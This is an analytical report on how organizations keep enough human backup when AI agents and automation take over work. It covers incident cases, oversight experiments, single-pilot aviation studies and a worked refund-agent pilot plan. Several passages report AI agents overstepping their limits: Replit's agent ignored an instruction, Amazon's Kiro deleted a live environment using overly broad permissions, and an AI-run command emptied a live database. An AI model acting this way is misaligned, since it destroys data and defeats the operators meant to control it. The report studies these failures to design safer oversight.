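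A team can also lose human backup even if no one leaves. Software teams usually have a second engineer read each change before it goes live. Agents write changes much faster than people can read them, so each change gets less review unless the team sets aside more time for it.

The following table uses invented numbers for a team of ten engineers who each finish two changes a day and spend an hour a day reviewing one another's work.

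| Situation | Changes a day | Total review time a day | Review time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 20 | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| Agents triple the output | 60 | 10 hours | 10 minutes |
| Agents triple the output and reviews stay as long | 60 | 30 hours | 30 minutes |
| No agents, but two-thirds less time for review | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

The review time per change is the same in the second row as in the fourth, where a manager has visibly cut the time for checking. Nobody has cut anything in the second row, and a staffing chart still shows ten engineers. To keep reviews at half an hour, each engineer would have to spend three hours a day on them, which would use up part of the time the agents were supposed to save.

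AI already writes a large share of the code at some companies, including 70 to 90 percent at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, according to Adversa AI. Reviews are likely to get shorter if managers enforce a target like that without also setting one for review time.

Some measurements suggest that review is missing faults. *AI Coding Incident Tracker*, a secondhand summary, cites a 2026 New Relic report in which AI-generated code often scored better in review but came with 78 percent more incidents in live systems. New Relic sells software for monitoring such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

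The figure's meaning also depends heavily on what New Relic counted. If a team makes three times as many changes and has 78 percent more incidents in total, each change is about 40 percent less likely to cause one. If the increase is per change, the same team has more than five times as many incidents. Either way, the people who repair live systems have more work, and good grades in review are weak evidence that the code is safe to release.

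Reviewers may also have less time to concentrate. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a workplace monitoring company, in which focused, uninterrupted work fell 9 percent after people adopted AI tools. The analysis covers office workers in general, and the drop is small compared with a threefold rise in changes.

Requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change would leave the reviews to fewer people. If only three of the ten engineers are senior and each review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 60 changes a day would take each of them ten hours. They would soon start approving changes they had barely read. Extra scrutiny for only the most critical systems, as in Treadwell's reported plan, is more realistic.

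Adversa AI suggests asking for confirmation only for the roughly 2 percent of commands that nobody can undo. For the team of ten, that is about one of its 60 daily changes, and an engineer could spend a full hour reviewing it. But someone has to identify that change first. The Prisma command that emptied the live database in July 2026 was supposed to compare two versions of the database's structure, and a reviewer could easily have put it among the harmless 98 percent. A password that worked only on a test copy would have protected the data even if the reviewer had made that mistake.

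AI can also add to people's workload without writing the changes itself, by finding security flaws that they have to fix. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some of the patches for such flaws caused system failures in November 2026. Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told the US Congress that the month's outages were related to this work. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine outages between 12 and 17 November, including ones at Microsoft, United, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, and notes that only the NSA outage was explicitly reported to involve patching. Rushed patches are a plausible cause of some of the others, but a faulty release can take down a large company even when no AI is involved, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

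## What the cases and controlled experiments show about recovery

The table compares ten of the trials described so far.

| Case | Trial mode | Backup before and after | Time from fault to harm | Could people undo the harm? | Had people practised the fallback? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Live control with a safety operator | Two people per car, then one | Under six seconds | No | Yes, but less and less often | A pedestrian died |
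| Waymo blackout, 2025 | Live control | A driver in each test car, then about 70 remote staff for 3,000 cars | Minutes | Partly: most cars drove on, but the delays remained | Daily, but with no known drill for a mass failure | 1,593 long stops; an ambulance lost 40 minutes |
| Tesla, 2025–26 | Staged handover | A monitor in every car, then none in some | Seconds | No | Tesla has not said | 24 crashes without monitors by September 2026 |
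| Knight Capital, 2012 | Live control | No known cut | Seconds | No | No | A loss of about $460 million |
| Toronto kidney model, 2020 | Silent trial | No cut | No harm possible | Not needed | Yes, as normal care | Researchers found and fixed the fault |
| Swedish breast screening, 2021–22 | Live control over which scans got a second reader | Two readers per scan, then one for 92 percent of scans | Months or years | Partly, by rereading scans | Daily | Radiologists found more cancers |
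| Utah renewals, 2026 | Staged handover | A doctor approves every renewal; later, doctors read a sample | Hours to months | Depends on the drug | Yes | No known serious incident; phase one apparently still running in autumn |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Live control | 2,400 staff, with 45 jobs due to go | Weeks | Yes | Daily | The bank withdrew the cuts |
| Replit, 2025 | Live control | One customer throughout | Seconds | Yes, from a checkpoint | Apparently not | The customer restored the data |
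| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Live control | Normally a second engineer's approval, but none for this change | Too short for a watching engineer to act | Yes, by rebuilding | Unknown | A 13-hour interruption |

The size of the cut in human backup does not predict the outcome. Knight did badly with no known cut, while the Swedish clinic removed the second reader from most scans in one group and its radiologists did better. The good and bad outcomes differ more clearly in how quickly faults did harm and whether that harm could be reversed. At Uber and Knight, which had the two worst results, faults did permanent harm within seconds.

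In Toronto, in Sweden and at Commonwealth Bank, the old way of working also continued. Doctors treated every child as usual, radiologists still double-read the scans of half the women, and the bank's staff still answered the phones. These good outcomes are weak evidence about recovery because nobody had to bring back a fallback that people had stopped using.

### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

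Most of these cases are known because something went wrong and a regulator, a court or a journalist looked into it. If three companies make the news after cutting their backup, the total number that made such cuts could be 30 or 30,000.

The cases also leave out successful rescues. A Tesla monitor who brakes in time leaves no crash report, and a trader who stops a faulty algorithm after ten seconds rarely prompts an official inquiry. The cases therefore probably understate both how often a cut in human backup does no harm and how often people prevent harm. These biases have opposite effects on how risky a cut looks, and the cases don't show which is larger. The cases may also make fast faults look harder to recover from than they are, because the ones that somebody caught in time are missing.

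Cases are more useful for showing how a recovery failed, if investigators reconstructed what happened. One such case can also refute a general claim. Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions as soon as the market opened, so noticing a fault is not enough to ensure recovery.

### Four explanations for a failed recovery

One way to separate the explanations is to ask whether twice as many people on duty, with the same tools and training, would have changed the outcome.

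| Explanation | Clearest cases | Would twice as many people have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Commonwealth Bank | Yes |
| Too little time | Knight, Replit, Kiro | Hardly |
| Too many requests at once | Waymo | Probably, if the company shared out the requests well |
| Lost attention or skill | Uber (attention) | Probably, but only with a second person in the car |

The Commonwealth Bank case is the only one mainly about headcount, but the bank reversed the cuts before they could do much damage.

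Knight lacked an automatic limit and a rehearsed way to disconnect its software, and the agents at Replit and Amazon had overly broad permissions. Staffing was not the main cause at any of the three companies.

The same Waymo team had coped with dark traffic signals for most of the afternoon, so its problem was not simply a shortage of staff. A team large enough for the average hour can be far too small for the worst one. Citigroup's monitoring desk had a milder version of this problem when clients started asking about the falling market.

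In the Uber crash, the operator was inattentive and had too little time to respond. The inattention mattered more, since an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

None of the ten cases clearly shows a loss of skill. This is unsurprising because most trials are short and the human backups had recently done the work by hand. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closest to real-world evidence of skill loss, but a change in workload may explain its result. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence because researchers can make the automation fail on purpose.

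### Taking over after the automation fails

Good automation can hide a growing fault until the fault is at its worst and a human has to take over. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe much the same weaknesses as Bainbridge and give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

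"Situation awareness" is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested its role in a navigation task partly automated by an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's decisions). When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

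Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out a decision to passively receiving one. If that is right, a person can watch carefully and still understand less than someone doing the work. Uber's new cameras could detect a driver who looked away, but not this loss of understanding.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, such as software that only diagnoses a fault and software that also chooses the repair. It used Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

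| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally meant better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. The second finding is less consistent, appearing in five of the nine experiments. Three showed almost no relation, and one showed a weak relation in the opposite direction.

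Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the software went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured manual performance after a breakdown. The result is a good reason to study the shift more closely, but weak evidence of how much it harms performance.

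Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these 18 studies, doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from how their parts interact. The Waymo blackout supports this argument, because a laboratory task with one person and one failure would not have revealed that stalled cars block other cars at the same time as the emergency hotline slows down.

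The objection is stronger against exact predictions than against the general finding that people take over less well after watching an automated system do the task. But students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and a student who learned the task that week has no long-practised skill to lose. The experiments therefore give much stronger support to the explanation that people lose attention and awareness than to the explanation that their skills fade over years.

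Evidence from partly automated cars, which a driver must supervise, is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found a level similar to ordinary driving.

### One person watching several cars

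A company can also reduce its human backup by giving each person more vehicles to watch. Estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle range from two to 12, partly because many experiments combined watching vehicles with helping them. Bogg and Birrell separated these tasks in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025).

In one experiment, 24 people sat in a simulated control room and watched three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute sessions. Each car was a video of a simulated drive around Coventry, England. The cars sometimes stopped, usually for an ordinary reason such as a red light. Participants had to spot the cars that were stuck and pass them to an imaginary standby driver. Each car had a problem meant to prompt a call about once every ten minutes, or 13 or 14 problems in a nine-car session.

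Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, participants tended to micromanage and called for help when the car didn't need it. Bogg and Birrell write that people could handle temporary surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance. But Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both could be true if performance visibly dropped but the drop was not statistically significant with 24 people. A company would be unwise to treat nine as a safe number on this evidence, especially for a whole shift.

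Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. That is fast enough to help a car stuck behind a parked van, but it is more than twice the time between Uber's radar first detecting Elaine Herzberg and the collision. A remote watcher who took that long to respond could not have prevented her death, even with only one car to monitor.

The limit of five to seven cars per person also explains why Waymo does not have people watching its cars. Watching 3,000 cars at that ratio would take roughly 430 to 600 people at a time, compared with about 70 who answer questions. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of remote vehicle operation, reports that some commercial plans have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. That may be reasonable if supervising means answering the occasional question, but expecting one person to notice, without being told, that one of 30 cars has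 gone wrong goes far beyond anything tested in Coventry.

Handing stuck cars to someone else also made the Coventry task easier than many real jobs. *Introducing ROADS* describes as an open question what happens when one person watching several vehicles has to take over one of them. If that person was watching six cars, the other five now have nobody watching them, so the company needs spare staff or has to accept the gap. A ratio of cars to staff measured on watching alone doesn't account for the spare staff or the unwatched cars.

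The number of vehicles one person can supervise varies greatly with the task. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that, in one research project, one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload. The field studies that *GURU* cites were less encouraging about a swarm of that size. Either way, a person can give a swarm one order as a group but has to handle stalled taxis individually, because each is at a different junction with different passengers.

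Better displays may raise the limit a little. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested touch warnings with people supervising ground and aerial vehicles. Touch warnings, with or without visual ones, improved situation awareness compared with visual warnings alone and did not add workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed while missing something.

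### One pilot at the controls

Aviation regulators have examined a reduction in backup before allowing it. European rules already let one airline pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during cruise while the other flies, and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep for two to two and a half hours while the other flies alone, so that long flights need fewer pilots.

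The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned researchers, mainly from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Nine crews each flew two scenarios, one in which a sick passenger got worse and one in which two hydraulic systems failed.

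The captain left the cockpit, and the first officer flew alone until deciding to call for help. The captain returned about two minutes after the call but was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after it. The captains had not slept, so this wait simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer began to divert to another airport without waiting for the captain. Four of those crews chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. One first officer did wait, and kept flying towards Iceland to give the captain time to rejoin. This took the aircraft away from other airports, although its systems indicated that the crew should land as soon as possible.

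Three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure as at or near the limit. One first officer switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only when a second alarm sounded. In 11 runs the captain did not fully keep to the waiting period, usually because they started helping early. A captain who had just woken from deep sleep might also step in early and make a mistake.

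The experiment was too small to estimate how often such errors would happen. No crew flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment also can't show how often two pilots would have picked the wrong airport at first. It does show that a second pilot, besides sharing the work, provides a chance to question a decision before the aircraft turns.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, bring together this experiment, another in a simulator, a survey and earlier research. (The title's abbreviations refer to flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise and for the whole flight.) Four problems weighed most heavily:

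| Problem | With both pilots at the controls | With one pilot asleep |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying falls ill | The other notices, after 90 seconds on average in one simulator study | Sensors are less reliable, especially for subtle illness |
| The pilot flying makes a mistake | The other can catch it | Nobody has found a full replacement for this check |
| An emergency needs two people | Both are awake | The second pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes |
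| The pilot flying needs the toilet | The other takes over | The pilot must stay strapped in, possibly for longer than they can wait |

Some results favoured the proposal. In the project's other simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting. The experiment also found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, though it involved few participants. However, crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after the rest period ended early.

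The final report concludes that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". One reason is that manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support the lone pilot. This conclusion is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot at the controls is unsafe. But EASA's approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the second person, whereas Uber removed its second operator and exposed the public to the result.

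EASA now plans to focus on developing new cockpit technology and using it in ordinary two-pilot flights, where a second pilot is present if a system for detecting a sick pilot fails. There may also be little reason to hurry, because Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit for airlines unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours.

### When cutting the backup costs little

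People can make a failure worse. Knight's technicians spread the fault to seven healthy servers, Tesla's remote operators drove cars into obstacles, and a human assistant at Waymo gave the wrong answer about a school bus. If such errors are common, an organization might lose little, or even gain, by removing some of its human backup.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) examined the needless calls from the Coventry experiment. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help (r = 0.83). More than half of the needless calls came while passengers were getting in or out and the car was behaving correctly. Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting.

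The researchers also tested an alert that turned the border of a car's video amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds. Without the alert, people made more needless calls but also more of the necessary ones. The amber border seems to have reassured them that the car understood its situation. Participants mostly followed the cars' own messages, stepping in 92 percent of the time when a car asked for help and leaving it alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't. A company needs watchers only for cars that get stuck without asking for help.

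A calculation with invented numbers shows when a watcher is worth having. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A watcher catches 90 percent of the errors but wrongly overrides 1 percent of the correct decisions.

| Error rate of the system | Errors caught | Good decisions overridden | Needless overrides per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 11 |
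| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |

In the first row, the watcher does more good than harm only if an uncaught error is more than 11 times as bad as a needless override. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping unnecessarily, so a watcher who can act in time is easily worth having in that case. A watcher probably isn't worth having for a $20 refund. As the system improves, errors become rarer but needless overrides do not, so the case for a watcher weakens unless the remaining errors are very serious.

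A human backup can also falsely reassure engineers, who may then leave out other safeguards. Uber relied on its operators while Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off. Judging by Volvo's simulations, the car would probably have been safer with that system on and a distracted operator than with the system off and two operators.

At Citigroup, too, blocks that nobody could override stopped far more of the order than warnings the trader could click past. But a person still had to notice the mistake and cancel the rest.

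Removing human monitors therefore does little harm when they could not act in time anyway, when they cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, or when mistakes are easy to reverse. An automatic limit or a safe stop should already be working before they leave. Uber instead removed the second operator while keeping Volvo's collision-avoidance system off.

The argument applies mostly to noticing a fault and stopping the system. An automatic limit could have prevented most of Knight's unwanted trades, but people would still have had to sell any shares the firm was left with. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops safely in a junction still needs someone to get it moving, and the number of people on duty matters a great deal if 800 stop on the same evening.

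## Staffing a pilot of AI agents in an organization

Suppose the refund shop has grown and now receives 2,000 requests a day. Its 40 clerks handle 50 each. Its managers want an AI agent to take over the work and expect to need only ten clerks afterwards, for hard cases and checks. The shop and its figures are invented, but the earlier cases suggest how it could run the pilot and when it could safely let clerks go.

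### If the agent stops

If only ten clerks are left when the agent stops, they can handle 500 requests a day, and the other 1,500 go undone. The table compares this with keeping more clerks or limiting the agent's share. The last column covers the case where the agent made faulty decisions for three days before anyone noticed, so someone has to recheck everything it decided in that time.

| Arrangement | Undone after one day | Undone after five days | Decisions to recheck |
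|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clerks; the agent decides all 2,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| 20 clerks; the agent decides all 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 20 clerks; the agent decides 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 40 clerks; the agent decides 500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

The backlog from a stoppage depends only on the number of clerks. Limiting the agent to half the requests doesn't help 20 clerks reduce it, because the other half already fills their day. But the limit halves the number of decisions to recheck and keeps all 20 clerks in practice. If a recheck takes as long as a new decision, ten clerks would need 12 working days to recheck 6,000 decisions, and 24,000 new requests would arrive in that time.

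A short outage is much less serious than a fault, because an agent that has only lost its connection can clear the backlog itself when it returns. The shop can't trust a faulty agent to do that.

The number of clerks the shop needs therefore depends on how quickly it can restore a working agent. If it can tolerate a backlog of 2,000 requests, 20 clerks are enough for a two-day stoppage, but a five-day stoppage requires 32. Going back to an earlier version of the agent could shorten the stoppage if the shop has already checked that the earlier version is safe. Knight Capital spread its fault by going back to an earlier version of its software without checking that it was safe.

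### Four stages, with all 40 clerks

The shop could hand over the work in four stages of four weeks each and keep all 40 clerks throughout.

| Weeks | Requests the agent decides each day | Clerks needed | Spare clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | None (shadow mode) | 40 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 500 | 30 | 10 |
| 9–12 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 13–16 | Up to 2,000 | 10, by the managers' forecast | 30 |

Before shadow mode begins, the shop should write down the test the agent must pass to leave it. For example, experienced clerks could grade 1,500 randomly chosen decisions against the refund policy, without knowing whether a clerk or the agent made them. The agent might pass if no more than 15 of its decisions are wrong and none is a serious error, such as refusing a valid claim for over $200. Utah set pass marks like these for Legion's prescription pilot but not for Doctronic's.

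Grading would take the time of about one and a half clerks, so the shop would need some overtime even in this stage. By the rule of three, 1,500 decisions without a serious error would still be consistent with a rate of one serious error in 500 decisions, or four a day once the agent decides everything.

After four weeks, the managers have to decide whether to move on, repeat the stage with a corrected agent, or give up. The hospital in Toronto found its file-format fault in a silent trial and fixed it before any child was affected. But a trial without an end date can keep a good system out of use for months.

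A shadow-mode log can't show whether the agent's payments would go through correctly. *Safe Rollout*, advice from the software-hosting company GitHub, describes four steps, the third of which can test this. An automated workflow first only reports, then previews its changes, then makes real changes to a target outside the live system, and finally writes to the live system. GitHub calls the third step "shadow evaluation", although it goes further than shadow mode. For this step, the refund shop could send the agent's payments to a copy of its payment system, which might reveal, for instance, that the agent pays twice when a customer submits the same request twice within a minute.

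### Limits on the agent

The agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than a clerk's. Amazon's Kiro agent could delete a live environment because it had an engineer's broad permissions. The refund agent needs permission to read orders and issue refunds, but not to delete orders or change customers' bank details.

The payment system should enforce the limits, since an agent may ignore an instruction, as Replit's did. In weeks 5 to 8, the limits might be $50 per refund and $15,000 per day. The daily total matters because a limit on each order would not have stopped Knight's faulty program. The system should also stop the agent if its daily number of refusals or payments jumps.

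The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives similar advice. It recommends access controls over prompts, and blocking an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached. One case study describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks any action outside the authorized limits.

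The refund agent should at first be allowed to pay claims but not refuse them. If it would refuse a claim, it passes the claim to a clerk. Its mistakes then cost the shop money instead of hurting customers, who might never complain. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which companies should consider requiring human approval, and the shop may never recover a mistaken refund. But the shop can afford to lose some refunds under $50, and IMDA also describes arrangements in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

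### A drill with ten clerks

Before the shop lets anyone go, it should test what happens when the agent stops, using only as many people as it plans to keep. A test with all 40 clerks at work would show only that 40 clerks can still do their old job.

In week 13, the shop could turn the agent off for a day and leave refunds to ten clerks. If they finish 500 of the day's 2,000 requests, the 30 spare clerks can clear the other 1,500 the next day while the agent handles new requests. The drill delays some refunds by a day but tests the small team while the spare clerks are still available to help. The Swedish breast screening trial had similar protection because its radiologists were still double-reading half the women's scans.

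The ten clerks may finish only 400 requests a day, perhaps because they spend part of the day answering customers who ask where their money is. The backlog after five days would then be 8,000 instead of 7,500. It is much better to discover this in a drill than after 30 people have left.

A second drill should test whether anyone notices a fault. Engineers could add faulty refusals to a copy of the agent's log, without sending them to customers, and measure how long staff take to spot the problem and disconnect the agent. Knight had no procedure for that last step. At least one drill should be on a public holiday, since Citigroup's mistaken order went through when its usual monitoring team was away.

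The shop should repeat both drills every few months. A good result in week 13 may not last, because the clerks will have handled refunds by hand only weeks before. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work manually, and recommends training and work experience to prevent this. A drill would show whether the training has been enough.

### Reserve staff for a bad week

The ten clerks can be overwhelmed even if the agent never fails. Suppose a faulty kettle raises the number of requests to 3,000 a day, and the agent has to pass 40 percent of them to a person because they involve injuries or damaged kitchens. The ten clerks can handle 500 of those 1,200 requests, and the other 700 would take 14 more people.

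Waymo's remote team had the same problem during the San Francisco blackout. The shop could prepare for such a week without keeping 14 clerks on standby. It could name 14 people in other departments who used to handle refunds, keep their accounts active, and give each a refund shift every month.

The people who back up the clerks shouldn't come from the team that answers the phones. Customers whose refunds are late will call, so that team will be busiest when the clerks need help, much as Waymo's hotline was during the blackout.

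### When to go back a stage

The shop should decide beforehand what would return the pilot to the previous stage. Reasonable triggers include more than 2 percent wrong decisions in a week's graded sample, any payment outside the limits, a failed drill, and a backlog of more than one day's requests. If the backlog is caused by too few clerks, the shop should bring in the reserve staff instead, because giving the agent less to do would make the backlog worse.

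A change to the agent should also count. IMDA recommends a full review after a material change such as a new model, because small changes can have large effects in complex systems. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in week 10, the grades from weeks 1 to 4 apply to a different agent. The shop could run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one for a few days before switching.

An organization can return to an earlier stage of a pilot only if it still has enough staff for that stage. Waymo could immediately go back to using drivers on the freeway because it still employed them. With 20 clerks, the refund shop can return to a stage in which the agent decides 1,000 requests a day. With ten, the agent has to decide at least 1,500 a day to keep the backlog from growing, so the shop can no longer return to any of the first three stages.

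### A separate decision about jobs

If the agent passes every test, the shop knows that the agent's decisions are good enough, but not yet how many clerks it needs. Commonwealth Bank misjudged how many staff it needed and had to withdraw 45 job cuts.

During weeks 13 to 16, the shop should therefore record the hours that clerks spend on refunds, including complaints, rechecks and the cases the agent passes on. If these hours add up to the work of 16 clerks, the forecast of ten was too low, even if the agent made no mistakes. If the shop also wants to keep the backlog to 2,000 or less during a two-day stoppage, it needs 20 clerks, or 16 plus at least four from the reserve.

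The shop should make this decision later than the one about the agent, preferably after a busy season. It should also keep the savings out of its budget until then, because a manager who has already promised 30 fewer salaries has a strong reason to call the pilot a success. But clerks who expect to lose their jobs if the agent passes have a reason to grade it harshly.

When the shop does reduce the team, it can start by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna has done.

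### What laws and official guidance require

Neither European law nor Singapore's guidance specifies how many clerks the refund shop should keep. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens the shop's job applicants could be.

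The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the current text of the main oversight rule. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The article specifies how many people are needed only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

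The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations remain free to arrange their own resources, so a company could arguably comply with one well-trained overseer for thousands of decisions a day.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly.

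The AI Act also regulates trials in which a developer tests a high-risk system in real conditions before releasing it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* gives the conditions:

- A regulator approves the testing plan. In most cases, 30 days without an answer count as approval.
- The people on whom the developer tests the system give informed consent and can withdraw at any time.
- The trial lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
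- People can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- Qualified overseers have "the necessary capacity, training and authority".
- After a serious incident, the developer fixes the problem immediately or suspends the trial, and it has a procedure for recalling the system.

The word "capacity" comes closest to a staffing requirement, but the article doesn't specify how much capacity is needed. The 2026 amendment extended these rules to AI in some regulated products, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. The rules seem to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment kept the Act's general starting date, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), and did not list this article among the postponed parts.

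Singapore's framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework recommends a gradual rollout and fallback solutions for serious malfunctions, and acknowledges that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale. It sets no staffing numbers, and GitHub's advice doesn't discuss staffing.

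The shop would therefore have to find its own number. Rules could hardly set one ratio for both refunds and prescriptions, but they could require a company to show that its remaining staff can handle a stoppage. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The refund shop's drill is a fairly cheap experiment of this kind.

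### The cost of keeping everyone

Keeping all 40 clerks through weeks 5 to 16 means paying spare clerks for 1,200 working days. At $200 a day, this costs $240,000, or about two months of the savings the managers expect from employing 30 fewer people.

The shop can compare this with the cost of cutting too early. Suppose it goes straight to 10 clerks but needs 20. Then 500 requests go undone each day. If the shop takes 14 weeks to notice the shortage and to hire and train more clerks, 35,000 refunds will be late. With an even chance of this mistake, keeping everyone is worth the money only if a late refund costs the shop more than about $14 in complaints and lost customers.

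That is plausible for a shop with impatient customers, but far from certain when the typical refund is $20. The objection is therefore serious for refunds but much weaker for prescriptions, where a late or wrong decision can put someone in hospital.

The shop can also reduce the cost. Half of it comes from the last stage, at $30,000 a week, so the first drill should take place at the start of that stage. Meanwhile, spare clerks can work in other departments, as long as they can return within a day.

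### The harm from waiting

A slow pilot also delays the benefits. If the agent can pay a valid claim in a minute and a clerk takes two days, four weeks of shadow mode make up to 40,000 customers wait longer than necessary. In a hospital, doctors could miss a correct warning about sepsis because of the delay.

But keeping the clerks delays only the savings on salaries. Customers get their refunds from the AI agent just as quickly with 40 clerks backing it up as with ten.

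The objection applies more strongly to a long shadow phase. If the first week's grades are good, the shop could reasonably let the agent pay claims under $20 in the second week, because mistakes would cost the shop little and customers nothing. Refusals and large claims should wait for the full test.

### Reviewers with nothing to do

Thirty clerks who watch an agent make correct decisions will soon stop reading carefully. Uber's safety operators showed how badly people do this kind of monitoring, and adding more clerks to the refund shop would leave each of them with even fewer errors to find.

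The spare clerks should therefore do refunds themselves instead of watching the agent do them. Each day the shop can send some requests to clerks instead of the agent, which keeps the clerks in practice and provides human decisions to compare with the agent's. Automatic alerts can flag sudden changes, and a few clerks can review samples of the agent's work in short sessions.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast approvals may mean that reviewers are approving actions without reading them. But reviewers will also reject few actions if the agent is excellent. To tell the difference, the organization could put 20 deliberately wrong decisions into the review queue each week and stop them from reaching customers. If reviewers catch 19, the low rejection rate probably means that the agent makes few mistakes,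 but if they catch only eight, they are missing too many errors for the review to be a reliable safeguard.

### When a lean pilot is enough

Some work doesn't need this much protection. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, replaced its own system for internal IT requests in 45 days, according to IMDA. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

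About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer. The user confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a selection of these requests every two weeks. An engineer approves every action in another 30 percent, and the agent takes no part in the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it isn't evidence that the arrangement worked well.

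Still, the reasoning is sound. An employee whose password reset fails notices immediately and can ask again. If the refund agent could only pay claims under $20, the shop could reasonably skip most of the shadow phase and use far fewer spare clerks. A customer with a wrongly refused $400 claim may give up without telling anyone, so the shop should keep more clerks for those cases.
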